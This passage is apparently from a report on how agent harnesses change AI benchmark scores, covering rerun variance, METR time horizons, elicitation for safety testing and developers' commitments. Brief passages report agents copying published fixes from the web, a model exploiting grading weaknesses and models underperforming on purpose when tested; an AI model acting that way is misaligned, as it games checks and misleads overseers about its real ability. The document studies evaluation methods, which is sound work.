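Going from the minimal to the full harness added 8.5 to 13 points. Within any one harness, the best and worst models were only 2.5 to 5 points apart.

### Dividing up the variance

Let B(M, H) be the score of model M in harness H. The variance of a set of scores is their average squared distance from the mean, and Zhang and colleagues divide it into three parts:

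Var(B) = Var_M[E_H(B)] + Var_H[E_M(B)] + interaction

For the first part, we average each model's scores over all the harnesses and take the variance of those averages. The second part does the same for each harness, averaging over the models. The interaction is whatever remains, and it is large when some models suit some harnesses better than others. (The 12 points in the earlier four-cell table that needed both a new model and a new product were an interaction.)

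In the table above, the models average 58.2, 59.0 and 57.2, while the harnesses average 53.2, 58.0 and 63.2. The total variance is 19.0, of which the models account for 0.6 (3%), the harnesses for 16.7 (88%) and the interaction between them for 1.8 (9%). Zhang and colleagues summarise the same data differently, reporting that the average variance between harnesses is 7.8 times the average variance between models.

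These percentages depend heavily on which models and harnesses the researchers chose. The models had similar scores, which keeps the model's share small, and one harness was deliberately bare, which increases the harness's share. The researchers don't claim the ratio is universal, and they acknowledge there is no standard way to choose a representative set of harnesses. Their limit of 50 steps per task may also have exaggerated the harness's effect, since it penalises a harness that wastes steps. In Liu and Han's tests, GLM-5.3-Flash averaged more than 80 steps in two of the three harnesses.

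### Running the same harness twice

Liu and Han asked how much a score changes when the same model is run again with the same harness and tasks. They call this a rerun and used it as the baseline for every other comparison.

The study ran seven models in three harnesses that programmers use, Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, with most settings left at their defaults. It excluded eight of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified because they need a public web service, and divided the rest into two sets. The first contains the 45 hardest tasks, which human annotators had judged would take more than an hour, and the second contains the other 447. All seven models attempted the hard tasks, and four attempted the larger set. Every model had at least one rerun, and five had reruns in all three harnesses.

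Liu and Han then compared pairs of runs task by task. On the hard tasks, a rerun changed 13% of outcomes at the median. Swapping the harness also changed 13%, and swapping the model changed 26%. The choice of which files to edit showed a similar pattern. On a scale where 1 means two runs changed exactly the same files, reruns scored 0.80, harness swaps 0.79 and model swaps 0.74.

Many of these changed outcomes cancel out, so pass rates change less. Averaged over the seven models, no two harnesses differed detectably on the hard tasks. Claude Code has many tools and mini-SWE-agent has only one, yet on the larger set they were 0.2 points apart on average, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to +1.2. The bounds are looser for individual models, where eight of the twelve comparisons on the larger set rule out a difference of more than 5 points.

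A single run can easily give a misleading comparison of harnesses. When DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash first attempted the larger set, its scores with the three harnesses were within 0.2 points of one another. In the second round, it scored 3.4 points lower with mini-SWE-agent than with OpenCode. That difference was statistically significant in the second round alone, but not when Liu and Han combined both rounds.

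The gaps of 2.5 to 5 points between models in Zhang and colleagues' table could also be mostly rerun variation, and so could many of the changes in ranking that they count as evidence. If two identical runs disagree on 13 of 100 tasks, as they did on Liu and Han's hard set, their scores will typically differ by about √13, or 3.6 points, by chance. Averages of two runs, which the table reports, would differ by about 2.5 points. The gains of 8.5 to 13 points from the full harness are too large to dismiss as chance.

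### Three models on 45 hard tasks

Liu and Han's results for three of their models show when the harness matters. Each number is how many of the 45 hard tasks one run passed.

| | Claude Opus 5.5 | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | HY4-Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 36, 37, 36 | 24, 23 | 23, 24 |
| mini-SWE-agent | 37 | 21, 20 | 26, 24 |
| OpenCode | 38 | 27, 27 | 21, 24 |

With Claude Opus 5.5, the harness averages range from 36.3 to 38 tasks, a spread of less than 4 percentage points. This spread means little, because reruns elsewhere in the experiment changed the count by up to three tasks. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the averages range from 20.5 to 27 tasks, a spread of 14 points, and reruns differ by at most one task. This is the largest harness effect Liu and Han found. On the larger and easier set, the same two harnesses were less than 2 points apart with this model.

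The gap between the two models is even bigger. Opus passed 11 more tasks than DeepSeek in OpenCode, about 13 more in Claude Code and 16.5 more in mini-SWE-agent, a lead of 24 to 37 percentage points. The harness changed the size of that lead, but even Opus's worst run passed 36 tasks, compared with 27 for DeepSeek's best.

The ranking of DeepSeek and HY4-Preview depended on the harness. DeepSeek was 4.5 tasks ahead in OpenCode, 4.5 behind in mini-SWE-agent and level in Claude Code, and both models averaged 23.7 tasks across the three. Someone who tested them in only one of these harnesses could have picked either model, depending on which harness they used. Some of this difference may be chance, but it is the situation that Zhang and colleagues warn about.

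In a third set of results, the harness accounted for very little of the variance in whether individual attempts succeeded. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, repaired the faulty tasks in SWE-bench Pro and ran three models in three harnesses on the 642 that remained. The task accounted for 32% of the variance, the model for 2.7% and the harness for 0.3%. Another 0.4% came from how well particular models and harnesses suited each other, and the remaining 65% was variation between attempts at the same task.

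The harness's share of the variance is 0.3% in Dan and colleagues' study and 88% in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, mainly because the first analyzed results on individual tasks and the second analyzed overall scores. An overall score averages over the tasks, which removes the differences between tasks and most of the random variation. Without those parts, about 3.3% of the variance in Dan and colleagues' figures remains, and the model accounts for 80% of that. The next table compares all the results on this basis.

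| Models compared | Model | Harness | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1, GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6 (Zhang and colleagues) | 3% | 88% | 9% |
| GLM-5.3, Kimi K3, Inkling (Dan and colleagues) | 80% | 9% | 11% |
| Opus 5.5, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (Liu and Han) | 92% | 5% | 3% |
| HY4-Preview, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (Liu and Han) | 0% | 17% | 83% |

The last two rows come from the same experiment and use the same harnesses, but the model's share falls from 92% to zero when HY4 replaces Opus. So no single percentage can describe how much harnesses matter, because it depends on how far apart the models are and how bad the worst harness is.

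Another weakness of Dan and colleagues' row is that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 scored at least 95% in every harness, so a better harness could add very little. Inkling had more room to improve, and its scores ranged from 84.1% to 91.6%.

### When the connection fails

Running a harness on a benchmark requires software that connects the two, giving the agent its task and collecting its answer. A mistake in that software can look exactly like a lack of ability.

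Zheng, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Claw-SWE-Bench*, measured this with the agent harness OpenClaw and the model GLM 5.1 on 350 software tasks. With a minimal connection the agent passed 19.3%, and with a full one it passed 71.2%. (Liu and Han quote slightly different figures, 19.1% and 73.4%, probably from an earlier version of the paper.)

In the minimal version, the model had to write its repair as a patch, a text file that lists each changed line with its line number and the lines around it. If a line number or a surrounding line is wrong, the benchmark can't apply the patch, even if the repair itself is correct. This happened on 69% of the tasks. In the full version, the model edited the files directly and the connecting software generated the patch, which reduced these failures to below 1.5%.

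About 62% of the patches that the benchmark could apply in the minimal version solved the task (19.3 divided by 30.9). This isn't far below 71%, so formatting accounted for most of the missing 52 points. Someone who saw only the 19.3% score would have concluded that GLM 5.1 was poor at repairing software.

Internet access can also inflate a model's score. In Liu and Han's early runs, the agents had internet access and looked up the published fix in 71% of the runs with DeepSeek and Qwen models. The researchers discarded those runs and blocked the network. Dan and colleagues found that one leading model had copied fixes from GitHub on 351 tasks it had apparently solved. When they blocked GitHub, the model solved only 237 of those tasks. The other 114 account for 16 percentage points on the original 731 tasks, so adding a web search tool to a harness could look like a large improvement.

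### Mismatched models and harnesses

A harness that works well with most models can still score well below other harnesses with one of them. On Liu and Han's larger task set, Qwen3.8-27B passed 70.1% of tasks with OpenCode, 78.2% with Claude Code and 79.3% with mini-SWE-agent.

Much of this gap seems to come from a limit on the length of a single response, which OpenCode sets at 32,000 tokens. Qwen sometimes reached the limit while it was still reasoning, and OpenCode didn't prompt it to continue, so the run ended. This happened in 34 of the 447 runs. Of those, 33 failed, and in 32 the agent hadn't changed any code. Claude Code's limit interrupted 52 runs, but Claude Code prompted the model to continue, and only one run ended that way.

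If we leave out the tasks on which either harness hit a limit or lost a run, OpenCode's deficit shrinks from 7.9 to 3.4 points against Claude Code and from 9.2 to 4.6 against mini-SWE-agent. The limit may explain about half of the gap. Liu and Han tested this by raising the limit to 131,000 tokens on 73 affected tasks. Successful runs rose from 86 to 99 out of 146, though chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 8% of the time.

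Results from a different benchmark fit the same explanation. *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models in seven harnesses on office, data and software work, and set the response limit to the maximum each model supports. In these tests, OpenCode was the best of the seven harnesses for Qwen3.8-27B.

Qwen scored lowest in that study with the harness Goose, getting 25.9 out of 100, compared with 65.1 in OpenCode. In Goose, Qwen kept calling tools named "read" or "read_file", which OpenCode offers in some form and Goose doesn't. Other models in Goose opened text files with a typed command. But Qwen made these faulty calls on only 33 of the 261 tasks that the researchers inspected, so they can't explain the whole gap. In some other runs, Qwen worked out the right decisions but never wrote the required files. GLM-5.3-Flash got its best score in Goose, so Goose wasn't a bad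 harness in general.

For the other nine models, the best and worst harnesses were 5.0 to 9.5 points apart. Yao and colleagues ran each combination once, so part of that gap is chance. Their scores also give credit for partly finished work. If we count only tasks with every part correct, GLM-5.3's success rate ranges from 22.3% in Codex to 35.8% in OpenCode. The harness may therefore matter more to a user who needs a complete report than the average scores suggest.

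Zheng and colleagues ran each of 21 combinations of model and harness three times and found real differences between harnesses. With Qwen 3.6-flash, scores ranged from 38.5% to 62.8% across the seven harnesses. Hermes Agent came first with all three models, which seems to contradict Liu and Han's finding that no harness leads consistently. But its lead over OpenClaw, which came second each time, was only 1.9 points. The lowest scores all came from GenericAgent, a harness designed to save tokens. Without GenericAgent and a modified version of it, the spread was 4.4 points with GLM 5.1, 5.6 with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and 10.3 with Qwen.

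Li and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that scores can still differ a lot between capable harnesses. On 63 hard command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 4, Claude Opus 5 passed 36 in the harness OpenHands and only 19 in PI, while GPT-6 Astra passed 31 in OpenHands and 38 in PI. Each task had one counted run, so Claude's five-task lead over GPT in OpenHands could easily be luck, but its 19-task deficit in PI is very unlikely to be. GPT probably does well in PI partly because PI sets no time limit on commands and GPT sets its own on more than half of them.

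*PolyWorkBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in office work, using 67 workplace tasks with documents in several languages. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.92 out of 1 in Claude Code and 0.70 in Codex, while GLM-5.1's scores in four harnesses were all within 0.01 of each other. Each score is the best of three runs for that model and harness. Taking the best attempt at each task instead narrowed Opus's gap from 0.22 to 0.14, so part of the gap arose because Opus could do some of the work in Codex but not every time.

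### Do stronger models need less help?

If a harness mainly makes up for a model's weaknesses, it should help less as models improve. *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by running ten Qwen and DeepSeek models in two harnesses, the simple mini-SWE-agent and the more elaborate OpenCode.

On 300 repair tasks from SWE-bench Pro, the pattern mostly held. OpenCode's advantage fell from about 6 points with the oldest Qwen model to 2.7 with the newest. The DeepSeek results were less regular. OpenCode hardly helped the weakest model, helped some of the middle ones more, and added less than a point for the strongest. The extra tools may be too hard for a very weak model to use and unnecessary for a very strong one.

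The pattern reversed on two other kinds of task. In ProgramBench, the agent can run an existing program but must write its own version from scratch. Only the newest models consistently did better in OpenCode on this benchmark. On all 200 programs, Qwen3.7-Max scored 42.9 in mini-SWE-agent, 51.7 in OpenCode and 52.3 in Claude Code. GitTaskBench, in which agents use existing code to reach a more open-ended goal, showed a similar reversal.

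Hu and colleagues think familiarity may explain part of this. Developers have focused heavily on bug repair, so newer models may have been trained specifically for it. Writing a whole program also gives an agent more chances to organise its work badly. On one program, Qwen3.7-Max in mini-SWE-agent ran the original 133 times without covering the original's main functions, and the version it wrote passed 25% of the tests. In a harness with better tools and specialised helper agents, the model ran the original 43 times and its version passed 68%.

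Adding components to that harness didn't always raise the score. Specialised helpers added 5.9 points for Qwen when the researchers tested them separately, but a component that shortened the agent's history lowered the score by 4.9 points, probably because it removed details the model needed later. The researchers designed the helpers for this kind of task, so the gain may not carry over to others.

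Most of the evidence that capable harnesses are nearly interchangeable comes from bug repair. Liu and Han also found no detectable difference between harnesses on spreadsheet and data-analysis tasks, but they tested only one model on those tasks. On long and unfamiliar tasks, the choice of harness may matter a good deal, even with the strongest models.

### The same score at different prices

Harnesses with nearly equal scores can differ greatly in cost. Over two runs of the hard tasks with GLM-5.3-Flash, Claude Code passed 41 of 90 attempts and OpenCode passed 36, which isn't a detectable difference. But Claude Code cost three to four times as much, and each solved task cost 4.28 yuan in Claude Code and 1.36 in OpenCode. With Claude Opus 5.5, the most expensive harness cost only 8% more than the cheapest.

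The difference comes from what the harness sends with every call to the model, which includes its instructions, its tool descriptions and the growing history. The instructions and tool descriptions take up about 16,600 tokens in Claude Code, about 7,000 in OpenCode and about 800 in mini-SWE-agent. Over 88 steps, these alone add up to nearly 1.5 million tokens in Claude Code, although providers charge less for text they have recently processed.

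A lighter harness isn't always cheaper, because the model may take more steps in it. DeepSeek-V4-Flash took 141 steps in mini-SWE-agent and 104 in Claude Code, and mini-SWE-agent used the most tokens of the three harnesses. In Li and colleagues' tests, GPT-6 Astra cost $4.66 per task in PI and $19.94 in DeepSeek's harness, where it also scored 8 points lower.

Measured product overhang depends partly on the budget in the formula. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the larger set, all three of Liu and Han's harnesses passed about 83% of tasks. They then recalculated the scores, counting runs that had written more than about 7,900 tokens as failures. Claude Code's score fell to 53.5%, OpenCode's to 49.2% and mini-SWE-agent's to 33.7%. An agent that knew about the limit might have worked differently, so these figures are only a rough guide. But they show that the overhang between two products can grow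 from almost nothing to about 20 points when the budget is tightened.

### Why this doesn't settle chat against agents

Every harness Liu and Han compared, even mini-SWE-agent, lets the model open files, change them and run commands. None of these studies included a plain chat window, so Liu and Han's results don't show that a model can do as much in a chat window as it can as an agent.

Liu and Han removed some of these abilities from Claude Code and tested it with Claude Opus 5 on the 45 hard tasks. The normal version passed 35 or 36. Without its file-editing tools, it passed 36 and 37 in two runs, since the model could still edit files by running commands. Without the ability to run commands, it passed 34. A year-old version of Claude Code also passed 34, at less than half the cost. This suggests that a year of changes to Claude Code did little for this model on these tasks, much like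 the 35 releases of Qwen Code.

The result without commands is surprising, because the model repaired about three quarters of the bugs without running any tests, though one run on 45 tasks can't rule out a moderate loss from removing commands. The model could still find the right files, read any number of files and save its changes. The search-based baseline in the 2024 SWE-agent experiment had no such access and repaired fewer than 3% of its bugs. Models have improved enormously since then, so the two figures aren't comparable, but they do suggest that losing access to the project would hurt a strong model's software repairs much more than losing the ability to run tests.

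A chat user with enough time can supply that access by hand, as with the invoices earlier. A person can also see where a change belongs when a patch has the wrong line numbers, which would avoid most of the failures in Zheng and colleagues' minimal connection.

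## Do capability tests understate what a model can do?

If an agent repairs a bug in a fair test, its model can repair that bug, but a failure shows only that the model didn't do it in that harness. GLM 5.1's score of 19% when it had to write its own patches, for example, was a poor measure of how well it could program.

In the overhang formula's notation, a test in harness H estimates S(M, H, t). The score with the best known harness, S(M, B, t), is at least as high. A test score is therefore a lower bound on what the model can do, provided that the agent didn't cheat and the tester didn't pick out the lucky runs.

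Even for the harness in the test, a few failures prove little. The nonprofit METR, which measures how well AI models work on their own, runs each of its tasks six times, as it explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A model with a 39% chance of success per attempt would still fail all six about 5% of the time. Six failures make a high success rate unlikely but not a modest one, and a modest one may be enough for someone who can keep trying. (Some models also recognise tests or underperform on purpose. That lowers scores too, but it is a separate problem from a weak harness.)

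### METR's time horizon

METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays skilled professionals to do most of them and records how long they take. An agent then attempts the same tasks, and METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time a person needs. The length of task at which that chance is 50% is the model's 50% time horizon. One way to write the curve is

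p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the human time, h is the horizon, and b determines how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half.

For OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR measured a 50% horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 30 minutes, which makes b about 0.82. On that curve, the model has a 29% chance of completing a task that takes a person eight hours. The horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the agent works. Agents usually finish several times faster than people.

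Some of this model's failures came from flaws in the tasks rather than limits in its ability. METR read through failed runs and identified seven problematic tasks, some of which were ambiguous and some of which required tools the agent didn't have. Without those tasks, the horizon rose to 3 hours 28 minutes. METR warns that this correction is biased, because nobody checked the successful runs for tasks that were too easy.

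The horizons are also imprecise. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, a January 2026 update with 228 tasks, estimates a horizon of 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 (95% interval: 170 to 729) and 214 minutes for GPT-5 (117 to 480). METR (2026) also reported in March that correcting a mistake in its curve-fitting had lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

The same ratio can also represent different amounts of progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) refitted the data for 26 models with a more flexible curve and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for the models than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A harness that doubles a short horizon may have improved performance less than one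 that doubles a long horizon.

### METR's harnesses against Claude Code and Codex

METR usually runs models in one of two harnesses of its own, ReAct and Triframe. ReAct is a plain agent loop. Triframe uses several copies of the model for each step. One copy suggests a strategy, others propose actions, and others rate the proposals. The harness then carries out only the highest-rated action.

People often doubt METR's results because Anthropic and OpenAI have put much more work into Claude Code and Codex than METR has put into the harnesses it uses. In February 2026, METR tested whether this mattered. A researcher ran Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, and compared the results with existing runs of Opus 4.5 in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe. Opus had 8 million tokens per attempt in both harnesses, and GPT-5 had 16 million. The researcher checked for technical faults by reading the runs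 in which the companies' harnesses did much worse, and rescored some correct answers that the grading software had rejected over a stray space or line break.

METR used a bootstrap to judge the role of chance, drawing many new samples at random from the results and recalculating the horizons for each one. If Claude Code were clearly better, it would have the longer horizon in nearly all the samples.

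| Model | METR's harness | Company's harness | Samples in which the company's harness won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | ReAct | Claude Code | 50.7% |
| GPT-5 | Triframe | Codex | 14.5% |

Opus did about equally well in Claude Code and in METR's own harness. GPT-5 probably did better in METR's harness, but the difference isn't statistically significant. In case Claude Code needed a larger budget, the researcher quadrupled it to 32 million tokens, but the time horizon barely changed.

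The commercial tools are designed for use with a person present, and the runs suggest that this is why they had no advantage. GPT-5 in Codex often ended by offering to do more, though nobody was there to reply. In one run, Opus in Claude Code made a four-step plan, identified its solution as poor only at the last step, and submitted it anyway, when a user could have told it to start again.

METR found similar results in other tests. In 2025, it saw no major improvement from using Claude Code with Sonnet 3.7 or Opus 4. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max did much worse in Codex than in METR's harness, with an estimated time horizon of under an hour compared with 2 hours 42 minutes, although the two sets of tasks weren't identical.

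These comparisons could easily have missed a harness that raised a model's success rate by 10 points. On the curve for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, raising the success rate on tasks of 2 hours 42 minutes from 50% to 60% would lengthen the horizon by 64%, to about 4 hours 25 minutes. That is well inside METR's interval for the model, which runs from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. Comparing two harnesses on the same tasks is more precise than the interval suggests, because some of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks and affects both. METR concludes only that the choice of harness "doesn't make a huge difference", which its evidence supports.

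A task-by-task comparison can detect smaller effects. When METR moved to Inspect, a testing framework from the UK AI Security Institute, it ran five models on the same tasks in both its old system and Inspect. GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher in the old system, and o3's horizon was 94 minutes there, compared with 78 in Inspect. METR took this as evidence that the two models were somewhat sensitive to the harness and its prompts.

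### Did the chart miss the progress of 2025?

In April 2026, critics of METR's chart also argued that it had understated what the best available AI could do since the spring of 2025, because METR didn't use Claude Code or Codex for it. Programmers had found AI far more useful in December 2025 than in April 2025, and the critics credited much of this to those two tools. METR's researchers replied that they had tested both tools and found no significant difference. The critics corrected their article, though they still found the result surprising.

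This is less surprising given what each group was comparing. A programmer who switched from autocomplete to Claude Code in 2025 gained an agent that could open files and run tests. The models METR tested could already do both. METR had originally built Triframe for o1-preview, which OpenAI released in September 2024, before Anthropic's engineers were using Claude Code. When a product catches up with the test harness, it makes a great difference to its users but doesn't change the chart. So the critics may well be right about why programming changed, but that would mean the chart had been ahead of the products.

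METR's tests also don't let users steer their agents, so the tests can't measure the benefit of a harness that makes steering easier.

METR's result doesn't extend to every model and every kind of task. Claude Opus 5, for example, did much worse with the PI harness than with OpenHands. METR now tries several harnesses, including Claude Code and Codex, on a small set of development tasks before it chooses one for the main test. This is a sensible precaution, since it requires much less testing than running every combination and should catch a bad mismatch between model and harness.

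The critics had a stronger point about long tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for 5 of those and estimated the rest. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours when it came out, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, and that the test can hardly distinguish between models at this level. METR has since labelled all measurements above 16 hours unreliable. For the strongest models of 2026, a shortage of hard tasks may therefore have hidden more ability than the choice of harness did.

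### How far can a finished model be improved?

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, tried to estimate how much ability testers might miss. They reviewed techniques that people apply to a model after its main training, such as better prompts, tools, agent harnesses and light additional training. These techniques improve different things, so the researchers compared them by estimating how much extra training would have produced each gain.

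Suppose a technique raises the benchmark score of a model trained with an amount of computing C. Let C′ be the computing needed to train a model that reaches the same score without the technique. The compute-equivalent gain is C′/C. If reaching that score without the technique takes five times the computing, the gain is 5.

Step-by-step reasoning is a good example because it leaves the weights unchanged. Google trained versions of its PaLM model with 62 billion and 540 billion weights on the same 780 billion tokens. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of weights times the number of tokens, so the larger model took about 8.7 times as much (540/62). On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, showing the smaller model examples of written reasoning helped it more than enlarging it to 540 billion weights. The compute-equivalent gain was therefore about 9.

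Writing out the reasoning makes the smaller model's answers up to ten times as long, but the larger model costs roughly nine times as much to run per token. An answer from either therefore costs about the same, and the smaller model's saving is in training.

Davidson and colleagues found that most of the techniques they surveyed improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would. Some of their estimates are below.

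| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Cost of each answer | Extra training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved examples in the prompt | over 26 on one benchmark, about 2 on others | 5 to 50 times higher | no |
| Step-by-step reasoning | about 9 on several benchmarks | up to 10 times higher | no |
| LATS, an agent that searches through possible actions | over 10 on a programming test | about 80 times higher | no |
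| Toolformer, a model trained to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools | over 20 on facts and mathematics, none on translation | unchanged | yes |
| A trained checker that picks the best of 100 answers | over 26 on a mathematics test | 200 times higher | yes |
| InstructGPT | over 3,900 at following instructions, none on many other tests | unchanged | yes |

Only techniques that don't use extra training can reveal a product overhang as the formula defines it. A safety tester has to consider techniques that use it too, because an attacker doesn't care whether the weights have changed. Extra training typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

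The researchers ran no experiments of their own and don't put much confidence in any single figure. To estimate Toolformer's gain, for example, they compared it with GPT-3, which took about 20 times as much training compute but came from a different developer. Differences in the training data could account for part of the result. They also left out many agents because a model without a harness couldn't do the task at all, which makes the ratio meaningless. The ratio is also meaningless for tasks that need the user's files when the model runs in a chat window that can't reach them.

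The individual figures are out of date. Davidson and colleagues already found smaller gains from step-by-step reasoning in newer models. Models now usually reason step by step without being asked, and SWE-agent's developers consider many of its special tools unnecessary. Developers have built many of the earlier add-ons into the models and their standard harnesses, so multiplying a current model's training compute by 5 or 20 to estimate its hidden ability would count those gains twice.

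The 2023 paper's broader prediction, that people would keep finding cheap ways to improve finished models, has held up better. Two examples are Claude Code's prototype in 2024 and the specialised helpers that raised Qwen3.7-Max's scores in 2026. It is harder to say how much improvement remains to be found. The paper did not settle whether the gains shrink as models grow, or how far they add up when someone combines several techniques.

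### Safe in one harness, dangerous in another

Suppose a developer requires strict protections for any model that can complete a certain dangerous task more than half the time. One model succeeds 30% of the time in the developer's harness, so the developer releases it without those protections. A year later, someone publishes a harness that raises the rate to 55%. The model now exceeds the threshold although its weights haven't changed, and with no new model to launch, the developer has had no reminder to test it again.

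A company that runs a model only on its own servers can still add a filter, restrict access or withdraw the model. Once it publishes the weights, it can't recall the copies, and people who have them can train the model further and remove its restraints. A company that plans to publish weights therefore needs to consider the harnesses of the next several years as well as today's.

Davidson and colleagues recommend a "safety buffer", which applies protections at a lower level of ability than the one considered dangerous. If a developer expects later techniques to be worth a fivefold increase in training compute, it could apply the protections to models trained with a fifth of the compute at which it expects danger. Too small a buffer leaves people unprotected, while too large a buffer restricts models that would never have caused harm. The 2023 estimates became outdated quickly, which makes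 it hard to choose the size with confidence.

METR built a different kind of margin into its assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. It extended the trend in OpenAI's time horizons by six months and, using a value near the top of the plausible range, projected a horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. That was below the level METR thought necessary for the catastrophic risks it was assessing. By February, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours. The measurement was very uncertain and the model was another company's, but the result suggests that METR's margin was less generous than it looked in November.

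The assessment also relied on OpenAI's statement to METR that it had shared any techniques or internal tools known to improve performance drastically. METR did not verify this independently. An outside tester can't easily do so, because a developer's best harness may be one nobody else has seen.

### What developers have agreed to do

The European Union's rules come closest to a general standard for elicitation. Companies that sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) can use it to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signing is voluntary, and companies may show compliance in other ways, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission's enforcement powers were due to begin on 2 August 2026.

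The code's safety chapter applies to models that pose what the law calls systemic risk. It covers models rather than whole AI systems, but signatories accept that their assessments should include the software around the model and the computing power available when people use it, as far as they can foresee these. In effect, they accept that a model's risk depends partly on its harness.

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) says that signatories must use elicitation methods that are at least state-of-the-art and minimize underestimates of a model's capabilities. These methods must match both what potential misusers could do and how the developer expects people to use the model. Examples include fine-tuning and adjusting the computing budget, harness, tools and prompts. Testing a model in a plain chat window wouldn't meet this standard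 if the developer sells it as a coding agent.

The code requires a full risk assessment before release and again under certain later conditions. Between these, signatories run lighter tests at "trigger points" that they choose and justify themselves. A trigger can be a date, a stage of development, wider access for users, a larger computing budget or a new ability to act, so giving a model new tools could count. But the developer may not have defined a trigger that covers an outsider publishing a better harness. Monitoring after release might catch the change, and so might the review of the company's safety framework that the code requires at least every 12 months, though the field can change a lot in a year.

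Anthropic used to rely on a more explicit margin. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025 allowed it to release a model under its existing safeguards if the model's abilities were "sufficiently far away" from set thresholds. In the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July 2026, Anthropic says it can't specify in advance which evaluations will settle whether a model has passed a threshold. The policy instead recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that the risk is low, and it commits Anthropic to publishing risk reports.

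This flexibility helps with elicitation because a company can revise an argument about risk as soon as a new harness appears, whereas a fixed test in a fixed harness goes out of date. For AI that could automate research, the policy also recommends considering internal tools that are "less restricted than product surfaces". A company's own staff may have access to abilities that its products hold back. The disadvantage is that outsiders have no agreed number to check, so the conclusion depends a good deal on who reviews the argument.

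For one such review in the autumn, Anthropic gave METR a private version of its August risk report and a large amount of unpublished data. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A developer and a careful reviewer could disagree about whether a threshold had been crossed even with the same evidence, which is a reason to set the threshold well below the point where models become dangerous.

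### When a test overstates what customers get

Safety testers want to know the highest score that anyone could get from a model. A test designed for that purpose can badly mislead customers, who want to know what the product will do in ordinary use.

A test that allows only one attempt can understate what a model can do with several. The Future of Life Institute notes that some safety evaluations of biological and similar risks report "pass@5", the share of tasks that a model completes at least once in five attempts. A model with a 20% chance of success on each attempt would score about 67% if the attempts are independent. The 67% figure is the right one for an attacker who can recognise a success and try again. A customer who asks once has a 20% chance of getting a correct answer, and one who asks five times also has to work out which answer is right.

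To measure how far such selection can go, METR calculated the time horizon of a "composite" agent that did as well on each task as the best real agent on that task. The composite's time horizon was about 10 hours, compared with 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max alone. METR thinks nobody could build an agent that came close to this with one attempt per task, because the calculation picks the luckiest agent after the results are in. Someone who treated the composite as the best known harness would therefore find a large overhang that no product could close.

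Cheating also inflates scores. Some of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's apparent successes exploited weaknesses in the grading, and counting them would have raised its time horizon to 3 hours 50 minutes. Generous token budgets can also make scores overstate what a model can do in products that allow far fewer tokens. METR gave the model up to 32 million tokens per attempt, though the benefit beyond 5 million was modest.

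Even an honestly reported score from a single attempt applies only to the tasks in the test. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, unlike most jobs. METR therefore treats its results as a rough upper bound on how agents will perform in the real world, although they are a lower bound for the tasks themselves. Earlier agents that could solve hour-long programming problems made catastrophic errors when they had to stock a vending machine or organise a simple party.

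In November 2026, METR tried to include more of this kind of work, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) presented the results. Models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A better harness might still reverse these failures, but one is harder to build for work that no program can check, because the agent gets no error message when its judgement is poor.

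Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the research group Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two models at the top of its capabilities index. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) finds a similar gap in data from OpenAI and Google. He reports that, at an 80% success rate, the time horizons implied by benchmarks are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure for its internal work and 41 times as long as Google's. The benchmark horizons come from converting scores on Epoch's index, not from METR's direct measurements, so the conversion may account for part of the gap.

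METR originally measured GPT-5's horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time on average, at about 2 hours 17 minutes. But its chances varied widely among tasks of similar length. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A customer whose weekly report resembles the tasks it always failed would gain nothing by trying again in the same harness.

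## When does a capability count as deployed?

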